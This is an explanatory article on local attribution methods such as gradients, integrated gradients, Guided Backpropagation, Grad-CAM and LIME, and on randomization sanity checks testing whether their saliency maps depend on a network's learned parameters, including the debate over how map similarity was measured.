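# Local explanation methods such as LIME and their sensitivity to model parameters

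## What is a local explanation, and why should it depend on the model's parameters?

A local explanation, also called an attribution, is a set of scores that measure how much each part of a single input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. For a photograph, the parts are usually pixels, and the scores form a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. For a sentence, the parts are words. The explanation is "local" because it applies to only one input. A feature that matters to a model on average may play no role in a particular prediction, and vice versa.

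People use these explanations because the models are too big to read. A doctor cannot inspect the weights of a network that grades eye disease, but can look at a heat map over one retina and check whether the bright spots are lesions. That check is useful only if the heat map reflects the network the doctor relies on. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues at Google Brain cast doubt on this in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They reported that several popular methods give much the same explanation after a network's learned parameters are replaced with random numbers. People often mention LIME, a well-known explanation method from 2016, alongside this finding, but the experiments did not include it.

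### Models and their parameters

Write a model as a function f(x; θ). The input x is a list of n numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, and θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training sets. For an ordinary feed-forward network Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, give the form

f(x; θ) = Wᵐ φ(Wᵐ⁻¹ φ( … φ(W¹x + b¹) … ) + bᵐ⁻¹) + bᵐ

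where the superscripts number the layers and are not powers. Each W is a matrix of weights, each b is a list of biases, and φ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on every unit separately. The usual choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. All the W and b together make up θ. The designer picks the architecture (the number of layers, their widths, the choice of φ) before training starts, so two networks with the same architecture differ only in θ.

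A classifier has one output per class, and an explanation deals with one class at a time. Most of the methods below use the raw class score, before softmax converts scores into probabilities. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used raw scores for a related visualisation because a class's probability can rise when only the other classes' scores fall. From here on, f means the score of one class.

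A local explanation method is then a map E that takes a model and an input and returns n scores:

E(f, x) = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

A local explanation method takes two arguments, the model and the input x. Papers often write just E(x), which makes the model easy to forget. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), the fuller account of the Google Brain work by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, uses this notation.

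This definition does not determine which scores are correct. As Wang and colleagues point out, there are n unknowns and only one prediction, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit, and there are no known correct scores to compare them with. Designers therefore start from an intuition about what "contribution" means, or from axioms they want the scores to satisfy, and have arrived at quite different formulas.

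### The gradient and its relatives

The simplest method is the gradient:

E(f, x) = ∂f/∂x

Each score is the rate at which the class score changes when that part of the input changes slightly. Simonyan and colleagues justified this measure by analogy with linear models, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it with a linear function whose weights are the gradient. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute gradient value among each pixel's colour channels.

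Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the input (the symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication):

E(f, x) = x ⊙ ∂f/∂x

Each score estimates how much the class score would drop if that part of the input were set to zero, an interpretation that comes from *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016). Because of the multiplication, a pixel with the value 0 always gets a score of 0. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If 0 encodes black, the map will never highlight the ball.

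Both methods look only at the slope of f at the input itself, and the slope can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used the one-variable network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although moving x from 0 to 2 is the only thing that raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x̄, such as a black image, to the actual input:

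Eᵢ(f, x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

Each score is that part's share of the change in output from the baseline to the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Its average is ½, and multiplying by the distance, 2, gives x a score of 1, the full change in f. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x̄), a property the three researchers call completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line.

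SmoothGrad also averages, but over noise:

E_SG(f, x) = (1/N) Σ E(f, x + gᵢ), with each gᵢ a draw of Gaussian noise

SmoothGrad averages the explanations for N noisy copies of the input. Smilkov and colleagues noticed that the gradient of an image network can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person, and reasoned that a local average would be more meaningful than the value at one point. They found little visible change beyond about 50 copies. SmoothGrad can be applied to any of the other methods, and a variant, VarGrad, takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean.

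### Methods that change the backward pass or stop partway

Guided Backpropagation starts from the gradient computation and alters one rule. To compute a gradient, the computer passes a signal backwards from the output to the input, layer by layer. Let R be the signal that arrives at a ReLU unit from above, and z the number that entered the unit on the forward pass. The two rules are:

- Ordinary gradient: pass R on if z > 0, otherwise pass 0.
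- Guided Backpropagation: pass R on if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise pass 0.

The resulting map is meant to show the parts of the input that push the score up through every layer. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced the rule in *Striving for Simplicity* to get sharper pictures of what activates a unit, and they noted that the result is no longer a true gradient.

A small network from the appendix of Sundararajan and colleagues makes the difference concrete:

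f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1)

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 the output is 1, and the gradient is (1, −1), since raising x₂ lowers the output by the same amount. In Guided Backpropagation, the signal that reaches the ReLU above x₂ is −1, and the rule blocks it. The scores are therefore (1, 0), even though the output depends on x₂.

Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, leaves the backward rule alone and stops the signal partway. An image network's last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on, each of which responds to some pattern and keeps track of where in the image the pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over the Z positions of each grid to get one weight per grid, then adds up the grids with those weights:

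αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂f/∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over all positions (i, j)

E(f, x) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

The result is a coarse map of the regions whose patterns raise the score of the chosen class. It is 14 by 14 cells for some common networks, much too coarse to show a cat's stripes. Guided Grad-CAM therefore enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, with the Guided Backpropagation map:

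E_GGC(f, x) = E_GradCAM(f, x) ⊙ E_GBP(f, x)

Guided Grad-CAM keeps the fine detail of Guided Backpropagation inside the regions that Grad-CAM highlights. Selvaraju and colleagues combined the two because Guided Backpropagation alone gave nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" on a picture with both animals.

These methods all need access to the inside of the network. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), needs only the model's outputs. It runs the model on altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), gives each part of the input its Shapley value, a game-theoretic average of the part's effect over all combinations of the other parts. Its general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, also estimates these values from the model's outputs alone.

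### A linear example

With a linear model, we can see exactly where the parameters enter the scores. The table uses f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with the input (2, 4) and, for integrated gradients, the baseline (1, 0). Its last two columns give the scores for two settings of the parameters.

| Method | Scores | w = (3, −1) | w = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (w₁, w₂) | (3, −1) | (1, 2) |
| SmoothGrad of the gradient | (w₁, w₂) | (3, −1) | (1, 2) |
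| Gradient times input | (w₁x₁, w₂x₂) | (6, −4) | (2, 8) |
| Integrated gradients | ((x₁ − x̄₁)w₁, (x₂ − x̄₂)w₂) | (3, −4) | (1, 8) |

For a linear model, the gradient is the parameter vector, and the other scores are the parameters multiplied by a quantity that depends on the input. If the inputs are independent, SHAP has the same form as integrated gradients with the average value of each input as the baseline. Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM have no entry because a linear model has neither ReLU units nor convolutional layers.

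*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* gives integrated gradients for a linear function as (x − x̄) ⊙ w/2, but the factor of one half is a mistake. The gradient of a linear function is w at every point of the path, so its average is w. Completeness, which requires the scores to sum to the change in the function's output, confirms this. With the first setting of the weights, the scores 3 and −4 sum to −1, which equals f(2, 4) − f(1, 0) = 2 − 3. With the extra factor, they would sum to −1/2.

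### Different parameters, same function

In the linear example any change to w changes the function, so it is tempting to demand that an explanation change whenever the parameters do. For neural networks that demand is wrong. Consider a network with two hidden units,

f(x) = c₁ φ(u₁·x + b₁) + c₂ φ(u₂·x + b₂)

and swap the units, so that the first now has the weights and bias of the second and the other way round. The list of parameters is different, but the sum is the same for every x. Any reordering of a hidden layer has this property, and as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) sets out, a layer with d units has d! orderings, which is already more than 3.6 million for ten units. ReLU networks have a continuous version too: double everything that goes into a unit, halve the weight that comes out, and the function stays put. Training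 can land on any of these settings. Two networks that start from different random values and learn from the same data typically finish far apart in their parameters while computing similar functions, according to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023).

Two networks that give the same output for every input should receive identical attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues made this an axiom, called implementation invariance. The gradient satisfies it because a function's slope does not depend on how the function is computed. Integrated gradients and LIME also satisfy it, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds SmoothGrad and SHAP. Some methods violate the axiom because they are sensitive to parameters even when the function is unchanged, which is a defect. For example, moving the bias in the small network above gives ReLU(ReLU(x₁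 − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), which is the same function, yet DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation assign different scores to the two versions. Both methods use their own rules to pass the output's score back through the layers.

Matching explanations across many inputs would discredit a method if they came from networks whose functions have almost nothing in common. A single match is only weak evidence against the method, because different functions can share a correct explanation for one input. For example, adding 5 to a model's output changes the function but not its gradient, which is correct because no part of the input is responsible for the 5. Two networks may also both recognise a husky by the snow behind it but differ on all other inputs.

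### Why this matters for debugging and audits

Ribeiro and colleagues described the kind of fault that people hope to catch. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction put weight on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The held-out accuracy did not reveal that the classifier had learned a spurious correlation, a pattern in the data with no real connection to the label.

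Someone who sees weight on "Posting" concludes that the classifier depends on headers, and someone who sees a heat map centred on a lesion concludes that the network depends on the lesion. Both conclusions assume that the explanation would have looked different if the model had depended on something else. Suppose a method highlights the lesion whether the network responds to the lesion, to a hospital's stamp in the corner of the scan or to nothing in particular. The map is then equally likely under each of these hypotheses, so it gives an auditor no reason to favour one over another. It may still look convincing, because a doctor expects to find the evidence in the lesion.

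Once a network's architecture is fixed, everything it learns from data is in its parameters. Adebayo and colleagues therefore concluded that a method must be sensitive to the parameters to help with debugging. This matters less for some faults. Sundararajan and colleagues found that several atoms in one molecule received identical scores from a chemistry network despite having different neighbours, and traced this to a mistake in the architecture that would have been there whatever the parameters were. But a spurious correlation gets into a network through training, so a method that returns the same map for the trained network and for one with random parameters can neither reveal the correlation nor show that it is absent.

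## What did the randomization experiments find?

The parameter randomization test compares two explanations of the same input. One comes from a trained network, the other from a copy of that network with random numbers in place of some or all of its learned parameters. Adebayo and colleagues modelled it on randomization tests in statistics, which compare a real result with results from artificially shuffled data. The image, the architecture and the explanation method stay fixed. The procedure has four steps:

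1. Explain an input x with the trained network, which gives E(f(·; θ), x).
2. Re-initialize one or more layers, that is, overwrite their parameters with new random draws. Call the new parameters θ′.
3. Explain the same x again, which gives E(f(·; θ′), x).
4. Compute how similar the two maps are, and average over many inputs.

Adebayo and colleagues drew the new parameters for their small networks from a truncated normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. A uniform distribution gave the same results.

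There are two ways to choose the layers in step 2. Cascading randomization re-initializes the output layer, then adds the layer below it, and continues down to the input until the whole network is random. Independent randomization re-initializes a single layer and keeps the trained parameters in all the others. Cascading randomization shows how an explanation changes as the network loses everything it has learned, but only independent randomization can isolate the effect of each layer, because from the second stage of the cascade on, the layers above are random too.

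The first stage of the cascade, which randomizes the output layer, already ruins the classifier, because that layer turns the network's features into class scores. If a method's maps stay largely the same after this stage, that is evidence against the method. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) write in *When Explanations Lie* that a method that ignores the last layer "can not explain the network's prediction faithfully".

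### Measuring how similar two maps are

Spearman rank correlation replaces the scores in each map with their ranks and then correlates the ranks. If no two scores are equal, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of scores and dᵢ is the difference between the ranks of part i in the two maps. The value is 1 if both maps put the parts in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Adebayo and colleagues chose this measure for their first paper because they thought the main use of a local explanation was to rank the parts of the input.

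The rank correlation ρ between the maps before and after randomization depends on whether negative scores keep their signs or are replaced by their absolute values. Suppose four pixels have the scores (4, 3, 2, 1) before randomization and (4, −3, −2, 1) afterwards. With the signs kept, the ranks from lowest to highest are (4, 3, 2, 1) and (4, 1, 2, 3), and ρ = 0.2. With absolute values, the two maps are identical and ρ = 1, because a pixel that raises the class score is treated the same as one that lowers it by the same amount. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still reports the absolute version, alongside ordinary Pearson correlation, for cascading randomization of a new image classifier.

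SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the maps as pictures. It slides a small window over both, five pixels wide in these experiments, and computes for each pair of patches a and b

SSIM(a, b) = (2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐ_b + c₂) / ((μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂))

Here μ is the mean of a patch, σ² is its variance, and σ_ab is the covariance of the two patches. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical maps.

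The last measure uses histograms of gradients, or HOGs. These gradients are changes of brightness within a picture, not gradients of the class score. The computer divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, measures how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each cell, and correlates the results for the two maps. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM and HOGs only for photographs, since both measures suit natural images better than digits on a black background.

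To find out what a low similarity score looks like, the researchers compared real maps for 50 photographs with maps of pure noise. Every measure came out within 0.005 of zero, so a high score means that two maps have something in common. But noise contains no shapes, so the comparison doesn't show how high two maps should score when all they share is the outline of the same bird.

### The workshop paper

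Adebayo and colleagues presented their first results in 2018 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They tested three networks. The largest was Inception v3, pretrained to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. The other two were trained to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST and had three hidden layers each. One was a convolutional network (CNN) and the other was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit receives input from all units in the layer below.

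Adebayo and colleagues used 200 images from each dataset. The photographs came from ten classes chosen for variety, including banjos and scuba diving. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Rank correlation was their only numerical measure.

On Inception v3, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same no matter how much of the network was randomized. For the gradient and integrated gradients, the rank correlation fell at first, then held steady as the randomization moved through the middle of the network. The "input-output gradient," as the paper calls it, changed most as the randomization neared the input, which surprised its authors. The small networks gave similar results.

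The methods already differed from one another, but the paper stated its conclusion for local explanations in general. It reported that networks with random weights produce explanations "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those of trained networks.

Adebayo and colleagues offered a conjecture about the cause. Split the network into lower layers g with parameters γ and upper layers with parameters θ, so that the output is f(g(x; γ); θ). The lower layers of an image network respond to simple features such as edges and patches of texture. The conjecture is that an explanation depends almost entirely on these:

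E(x) ∝ h(g(x; γ))

where h stands for whatever the particular method does. Since θ does not appear on the right, randomizing the upper layers would leave the map as it was.

This cannot fully account for the results, because γ does appear and the cascade eventually randomizes the lower layers too. The conjecture therefore has a second part, that the architecture largely determines what the lower layers compute, even with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues supported this with an experiment by Alain and Bengio, in which features from an untrained CNN were good enough to classify MNIST digits with a test error of 2%. This evidence is indirect because it shows only that random layers preserve a lot of information about the image, which an explanation method need not return.

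### What the larger paper changed

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* replaced the workshop paper before the end of 2018. In a note added to the earlier paper, Adebayo and colleagues explained that they did this to expand the findings and to address objections from Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had argued in *A Note About* that much of the reported similarity came from the use of absolute values.

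The new experiments added gradient times input, Grad-CAM on its own, and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. Adebayo and colleagues now computed rank correlations and drew the maps both with and without signs. They randomized Inception v3 in 17 stages, each time resetting all the filters, biases and normalization variables in a block of the network.

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps both changed as the cascading randomization moved down the network, and Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. They set no threshold for a pass, though, and whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM values stayed among the highest, close to those for Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed.

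Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. On a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird is still visible in their maps after several blocks of the network have been randomized. The rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM and HOGs all reflected this resemblance. When the signs were kept, however, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. On Inception v3, the signed curves for both methods coincided with the plain gradient's, so by this measure they are exactly as sensitive as the gradient, which passed the test.

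Adebayo and colleagues took this as a warning about judging maps by eye. Randomization had scrambled which pixels counted for the class and which counted against it, but a person who sees the outline of a bird in both maps will easily miss the difference.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper by Adebayo and colleagues, asked how much the results depended on how the random numbers were drawn. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) helps answer this for integrated gradients. It repeated the test on an Inception network with Xavier initialization, a common scheme that adjusts the spread of the random numbers to the size of each layer. The signed rank correlation again dropped close to zero once the last layer was randomized, and it stayed there as the rest of the network was randomized.

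Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did worst. Adebayo and colleagues reported that the maps from these two methods did not change on any network or dataset, however many layers the cascade had randomized. When they randomized one layer at a time, the maps stayed nearly the same whichever layer they chose. In a medical example, they applied Guided Backpropagation to an Inception v4 network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray. The maps from the trained network and a network with completely random weights were "virtually indistinguishable".

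The larger paper supports a narrower claim than the one in the workshop paper's title. Of the methods in its main experiments, the gradient and Grad-CAM pass, two others fail outright, and the results for methods that multiply by the input depend on whether the comparison takes the signs of the attributions into account. Adebayo and colleagues described the paper as a step towards stricter evaluation of new methods "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

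### A bug in the Guided Backpropagation experiments

The claim that Guided Backpropagation maps never change came partly from a programming error. Sixt and colleagues repeated the cascade on VGG-16, an older image network, and obtained different maps. They then confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code had kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical while the layers nearest the input became random.

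Adebayo and colleagues wrote in a correction on their code page that Guided Backpropagation is insensitive to the weights of the higher layers, but that randomizing the lower layers does distort its maps. They added that even a completely random network produces a map that looks a lot like the input image, and that their overall findings still hold.

The corrected result still counts against Guided Backpropagation. Its map stayed the same when Sixt and colleagues randomized the last layer of VGG-16, which is where the network tells one class from another. Selvaraju and colleagues similarly observed that the method gives nearly the same map for "cat" and for "dog". Such a map can contain some information about the lower layers, but it doesn't help explain why the network chose one class over another.

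The case against Guided Grad-CAM is weaker. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the Guided Grad-CAM maps in the draft by Adebayo and colleagues looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the Guided Backpropagation maps next to them. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, so it must be zero wherever Grad-CAM is zero. Yet the reviewer found a corner of one image where Grad-CAM was zero and Guided Grad-CAM was not.

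The reported results also conflict with each other. If randomizing the top layers changes the region that Grad-CAM highlights, then Guided Grad-CAM, the product of Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, has to change as well. The fine detail inside that region may stay the same, but it is hard to see how Grad-CAM could pass the test if Guided Grad-CAM did not change at all. The published correction deals only with Guided Backpropagation.

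### Training on shuffled labels

The larger paper's second experiment, the label randomization test, compares a network trained on the true labels with one that has the same architecture and learns from the same images, but with the labels randomly shuffled, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7. Zhang and colleagues had shown earlier that large networks can memorize the label of each image individually, even when the labels are shuffled. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network with shuffled labels until it got more than 95% of those training labels right. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing.

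They then generated explanations for both networks' predictions on the same test images. A method that gives the same map for each network reveals nothing about how images and labels were related in the original data. Their example is a network that reads CT scans. If the explanation stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot depend on how the scans relate to the real diagnoses.

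The experiments covered MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but not ImageNet. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke up into less connected regions. Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input maps changed mostly in sign, while the shape of the digit remained easy to see. Guided Backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but for the network trained on shuffled labels they still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues thought that an analyst who saw only the integrated gradients or gradient-times-input maps from that network could mistake them for legitimate explanations.

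Another NeurIPS reviewer was not fully convinced by the reasoning of Adebayo and colleagues. The features that help a network classify an image might be the same ones that help it memorize the image, in which case a correct method should give similar maps. This objection is stronger for MNIST because most of a digit image is black background that varies little between images, so both networks have to rely on the pixels in and around the strokes. A method therefore hasn't necessarily failed if both maps highlight the digit. The order and signs of the scores within the digit are more informative, and the signs did change for integrated gradients.

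After the authors replied, the reviewer supported the paper and still hoped to see a difference between the two networks, but found that it still lacked a thorough discussion of this test. The parameter test is less open to the objection, because a network with random parameters has neither learned to classify nor memorized anything.

### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector is a classical image-processing tool that marks where brightness changes sharply, without using a trained model or any information about classes. Adebayo and colleagues ran one on photographs of a junco, an ear of corn and a wheaten terrier, and compared the results with the saliency maps for Inception v3. Several of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output. The edge detector even highlighted parts of the picture that a viewer would consider relevant to the class, such as the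 outline of the bird.

Guided Backpropagation and its variants, the methods that changed least under randomization, were the closest matches to the edge detector by SSIM. Adebayo and colleagues also blanked out everything in an image except its edges and applied the explanation methods to what was left. The Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much the same as those for the full image.

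The reviewers of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues found this comparison less persuasive than the randomization tests. One called the resemblance unsurprising, since neural networks also process edges and shapes. Another saw only a partial resemblance and noted that the remaining differences might come from the model. Both points are fair, because if a network recognizes a junco by its outline, a correct explanation will look like the outline. The comparison alone therefore cannot show that a method is flawed. For Guided Backpropagation, the stronger evidence is that the map stays the same when the top layers change.

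The edge detector does show that checking whether the maps look sensible is not a reliable way to judge a method. A viewer who already knows that the picture shows a bird will read a bird-shaped map as the network's evidence for "bird", but the edge detector produced such a map even though it cannot recognize birds.

### LIME and other methods outside the main experiments

Neither of the 2018 papers ran LIME. In the workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues list it among other ways to obtain local explanations, and say they chose methods based on ease of implementation, running time and memory. LIME is slow because it needs many queries for every image, and the experiments used 200 images per dataset and a new network at every stage of the cascade. Its absence therefore does not show whether LIME is sensitive to model parameters.

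The results for gradient times input also apply to methods that are equivalent to it. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that one version of DeepLIFT and a common form of layer-wise relevance propagation reduce to gradient times input on ReLU networks without biases, provided the baseline is zero. The proof does not cover LIME, whose scores also depend on how the user divides up and alters the image.

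One reviewer complained that every method in the draft was a version of the gradient or of gradient times input. The appendix of the final paper by Adebayo and colleagues includes DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation on MNIST, as well as a method by Fong and Vedaldi. This last method finds a small region of the image whose removal lowers the class score. It is the closest to LIME in either paper, since it also changes the input and measures the effect on the output. But it uses the network's gradient to search for a single mask, whereas LIME requires only the network's outputs.

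## How much of the finding came from the way similarity was measured?

In June 2018 Sundararajan and Taly argued that two choices in the analysis had produced most of the similarity reported in the workshop paper. They re-examined only integrated gradients, a method they had both helped to invent, using MNIST digits. Adebayo and colleagues had compared the sizes of the scores and ignored their signs, a step that the paper's text does not mention. They had also counted pixels that score zero for every possible network. With both choices corrected, the scores for a trained network and a random one were uncorrelated.

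Sundararajan and Taly argued only that the workshop paper had not shown local explanation methods to be untrustworthy. They wrote that they had not shown the methods to be trustworthy either. They suspected that the same two choices affected other methods and tasks, but did not test any of these.

### Pixels that score zero for every network

Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient at each pixel by xᵢ − x̄ᵢ, the difference between the image and the baseline. With a black baseline, that difference is zero at every black pixel, so nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image score zero whatever the model's parameters are.

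A small example shows what this does to the rank correlation. Take ten pixels, eight of them black, with a score of 0 in both maps. The other two score (1, 2) in one map and (2, 1) in the other. The eight zeros tie for the lowest ranks and share the average, 4.5, while the other two pixels get ranks 9 and 10. The shortcut formula for ρ assumes that there are no ties, so here we have to correlate the ranks directly. Their mean is 5.5, and the zeros lie 1 below it:

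ρ = (8 × 1² + 3.5 × 4.5 + 4.5 × 3.5) / (8 × 1² + 3.5² + 4.5²) = 39.5 / 40.5 ≈ 0.975

The two maps look almost identical by this measure, but they rank the two pixels that can vary in opposite orders, so ρ = −1 for those pixels.

The same calculation works for any image. Suppose that k of the n pixels are zero in both maps, that the other m = n − k have positive scores without ties, and that the rank correlation over those m pixels is r. Then

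ρ = (3kn + r(m² − 1)) / (3kn + m² − 1)

If 627 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image are black, ρ is 0.98 when the remaining scores are unrelated (r = 0), and still 0.97 when their order is reversed (r = −1). Sundararajan and Taly found the same effect in a simulation with random positive scores, where the correlation was already above 0.8 when half of the 784 entries were zero in both lists.

The workshop paper's correlation for integrated gradients on the MNIST CNN was close to 1. No other result was possible with this measure, so the correlation is almost no evidence about the method. Random scores on the strokes of the digit would also have given a correlation close to 1.

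The shared zeros raise the correlation because taking absolute values puts them all at the bottom of the ranking. If the signs are kept, the zeros fall between the negative and positive scores, and they no longer raise the correlation as long as positive and negative scores are about equally common.

### The input that both maps share

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the cascading randomization on a CNN with three hidden layers and averaged the results over 50 random MNIST images. The correlation with the original map depended on how they compared the scores:

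| Scores compared | Pixels included | Rank correlation after randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | All | Nearly 1 |
| Absolute values | Only those that are not black | About 0.4 |
| Signs kept | All | 0 |

Without the black pixels, the correlation of absolute values dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was random, then levelled off at 0.4. The remaining correlation comes from the factor xᵢ − x̄ᵢ, which is the pixel's brightness when the baseline is black. Once the output layer is random, the gradients are effectively random too, so each map is the same image multiplied by a different set of random numbers.

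If one pixel is ten times as bright as another and each is multiplied by its own random number between −1 and 1, the brighter pixel gets the larger absolute score 95% of the time. Two maps made with unrelated random numbers therefore agree on the order of these two pixels about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. If we keep the signs, agreement falls to 50%, because the brighter pixel is as likely to get a large negative score as a large positive one.

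Sundararajan and Taly measured the size of this effect on MNIST. When they multiplied the same image by each of two random vectors, the absolute values of the two products had an average rank correlation of 0.424 over the nonblack pixels (99% confidence interval 0.413 to 0.437). The correlation between the trained and the randomized network settled at about the same level, as one would expect if the two networks' gradients had nothing in common.

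### The answer in the larger paper

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues accepted the numerical point and reported rank correlations both with and without signs. But they remained concerned about the method, because people look at the picture rather than a ranking of numbers, and the junco maps still looked alike.

Adebayo and colleagues traced this resemblance to the input with an experiment on ImageNet photographs. They kept an image x fixed, replaced the gradients with two random vectors u and v, and compared x ⊙ u with x ⊙ v. The input dominated the product, even as they increased the noise. The result with more noise adds little if they only made the random numbers larger, since that multiplies the whole map by a constant and leaves its ranking unchanged. They concluded that methods of this kind "could conceivably mostly return the input" when the gradients look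 noisy, which they often do.

This is essentially the experiment that gave Sundararajan and Taly their 0.424. Both groups agree that maps with unrelated gradients can resemble each other because they come from the same image. Sundararajan and Taly treat that resemblance as a baseline to allow for when interpreting the correlation. Adebayo and colleagues treat it as a flaw in what the user sees, and point out that for a linear model with random weights, the gradient map is white noise but the integrated gradients map is a noisy copy of the image.

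Taking absolute values cannot explain all of the similarity that Adebayo and colleagues found on photographs, because SSIM and the HOG measure still showed a resemblance on maps that kept their signs. But SSIM has its own version of the shared-zeros problem. Where both maps are flat and close to zero, the means, variances and covariance in its formula are nearly zero. That leaves only the constants c₁ and c₂, so the result is close to 1.

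*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* measured how much of the SSIM comes from the input by comparing ordinary integrated gradients with a version that omits the multiplication by x − x̄. It used an Inception network and ten random draws for each stage of the cascade. Without the multiplication, SSIM fell by almost half, and the maps looked random from the third layer of the cascade on, while the ordinary maps did not. The rank correlation was near zero for both versions. Multiplying by the input therefore accounts for much of the visual resemblance, but not all of the SSIM. Flat patches may explain some of the rest.

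### Which comparison is right?

The note is right about the MNIST result, since the black pixels alone guarantee a correlation close to 1. Photographs contain far fewer exactly black pixels, so the shared zeros matter much less there. The shared input and the choice between signed and absolute scores still matter.

Absolute values are reasonable for showing which pixels mattered, because a pixel that strongly lowers the class score matters too. But they work poorly for checking whether two explanations agree, since they treat opposite scores as equal. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, also argue that the test needs signed scores.

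The sign of a pixel's attribution means more for some methods and datasets than for others. For integrated gradients, it shows whether the pixel raised or lowered the output relative to the baseline. For the plain gradient, it shows whether making the pixel brighter would raise the score, which can depend on the contrast between an object and its background. In Smilkov and colleagues' example of a classifier that recognizes balls, a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient, and a white ball on a darker background has a positive one. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. In MNIST, the digits are always white, so a positive gradient counts as evidence for the class.

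Signed comparisons can exaggerate a change. Sixt and colleagues found that for deep Taylor decomposition and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation, randomizing the last layer sometimes reverses the sign of the whole map. The signed rank correlation would then be −1, which suggests a drastic change, although the map shows the same shapes with the colours swapped. They therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its inverse, and kept the higher SSIM. A correlation of 0 is also limited as evidence, since a method that returned pure noise would produce it too.

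The signed scores from integrated gradients do depend on the network's parameters, and the claim that they stay much the same after randomization is wrong. A user may still be unable to see this dependence in a heat map. The remaining objection is that the heat map contains a copy of the input, which a viewer can mistake for something the network has learned.

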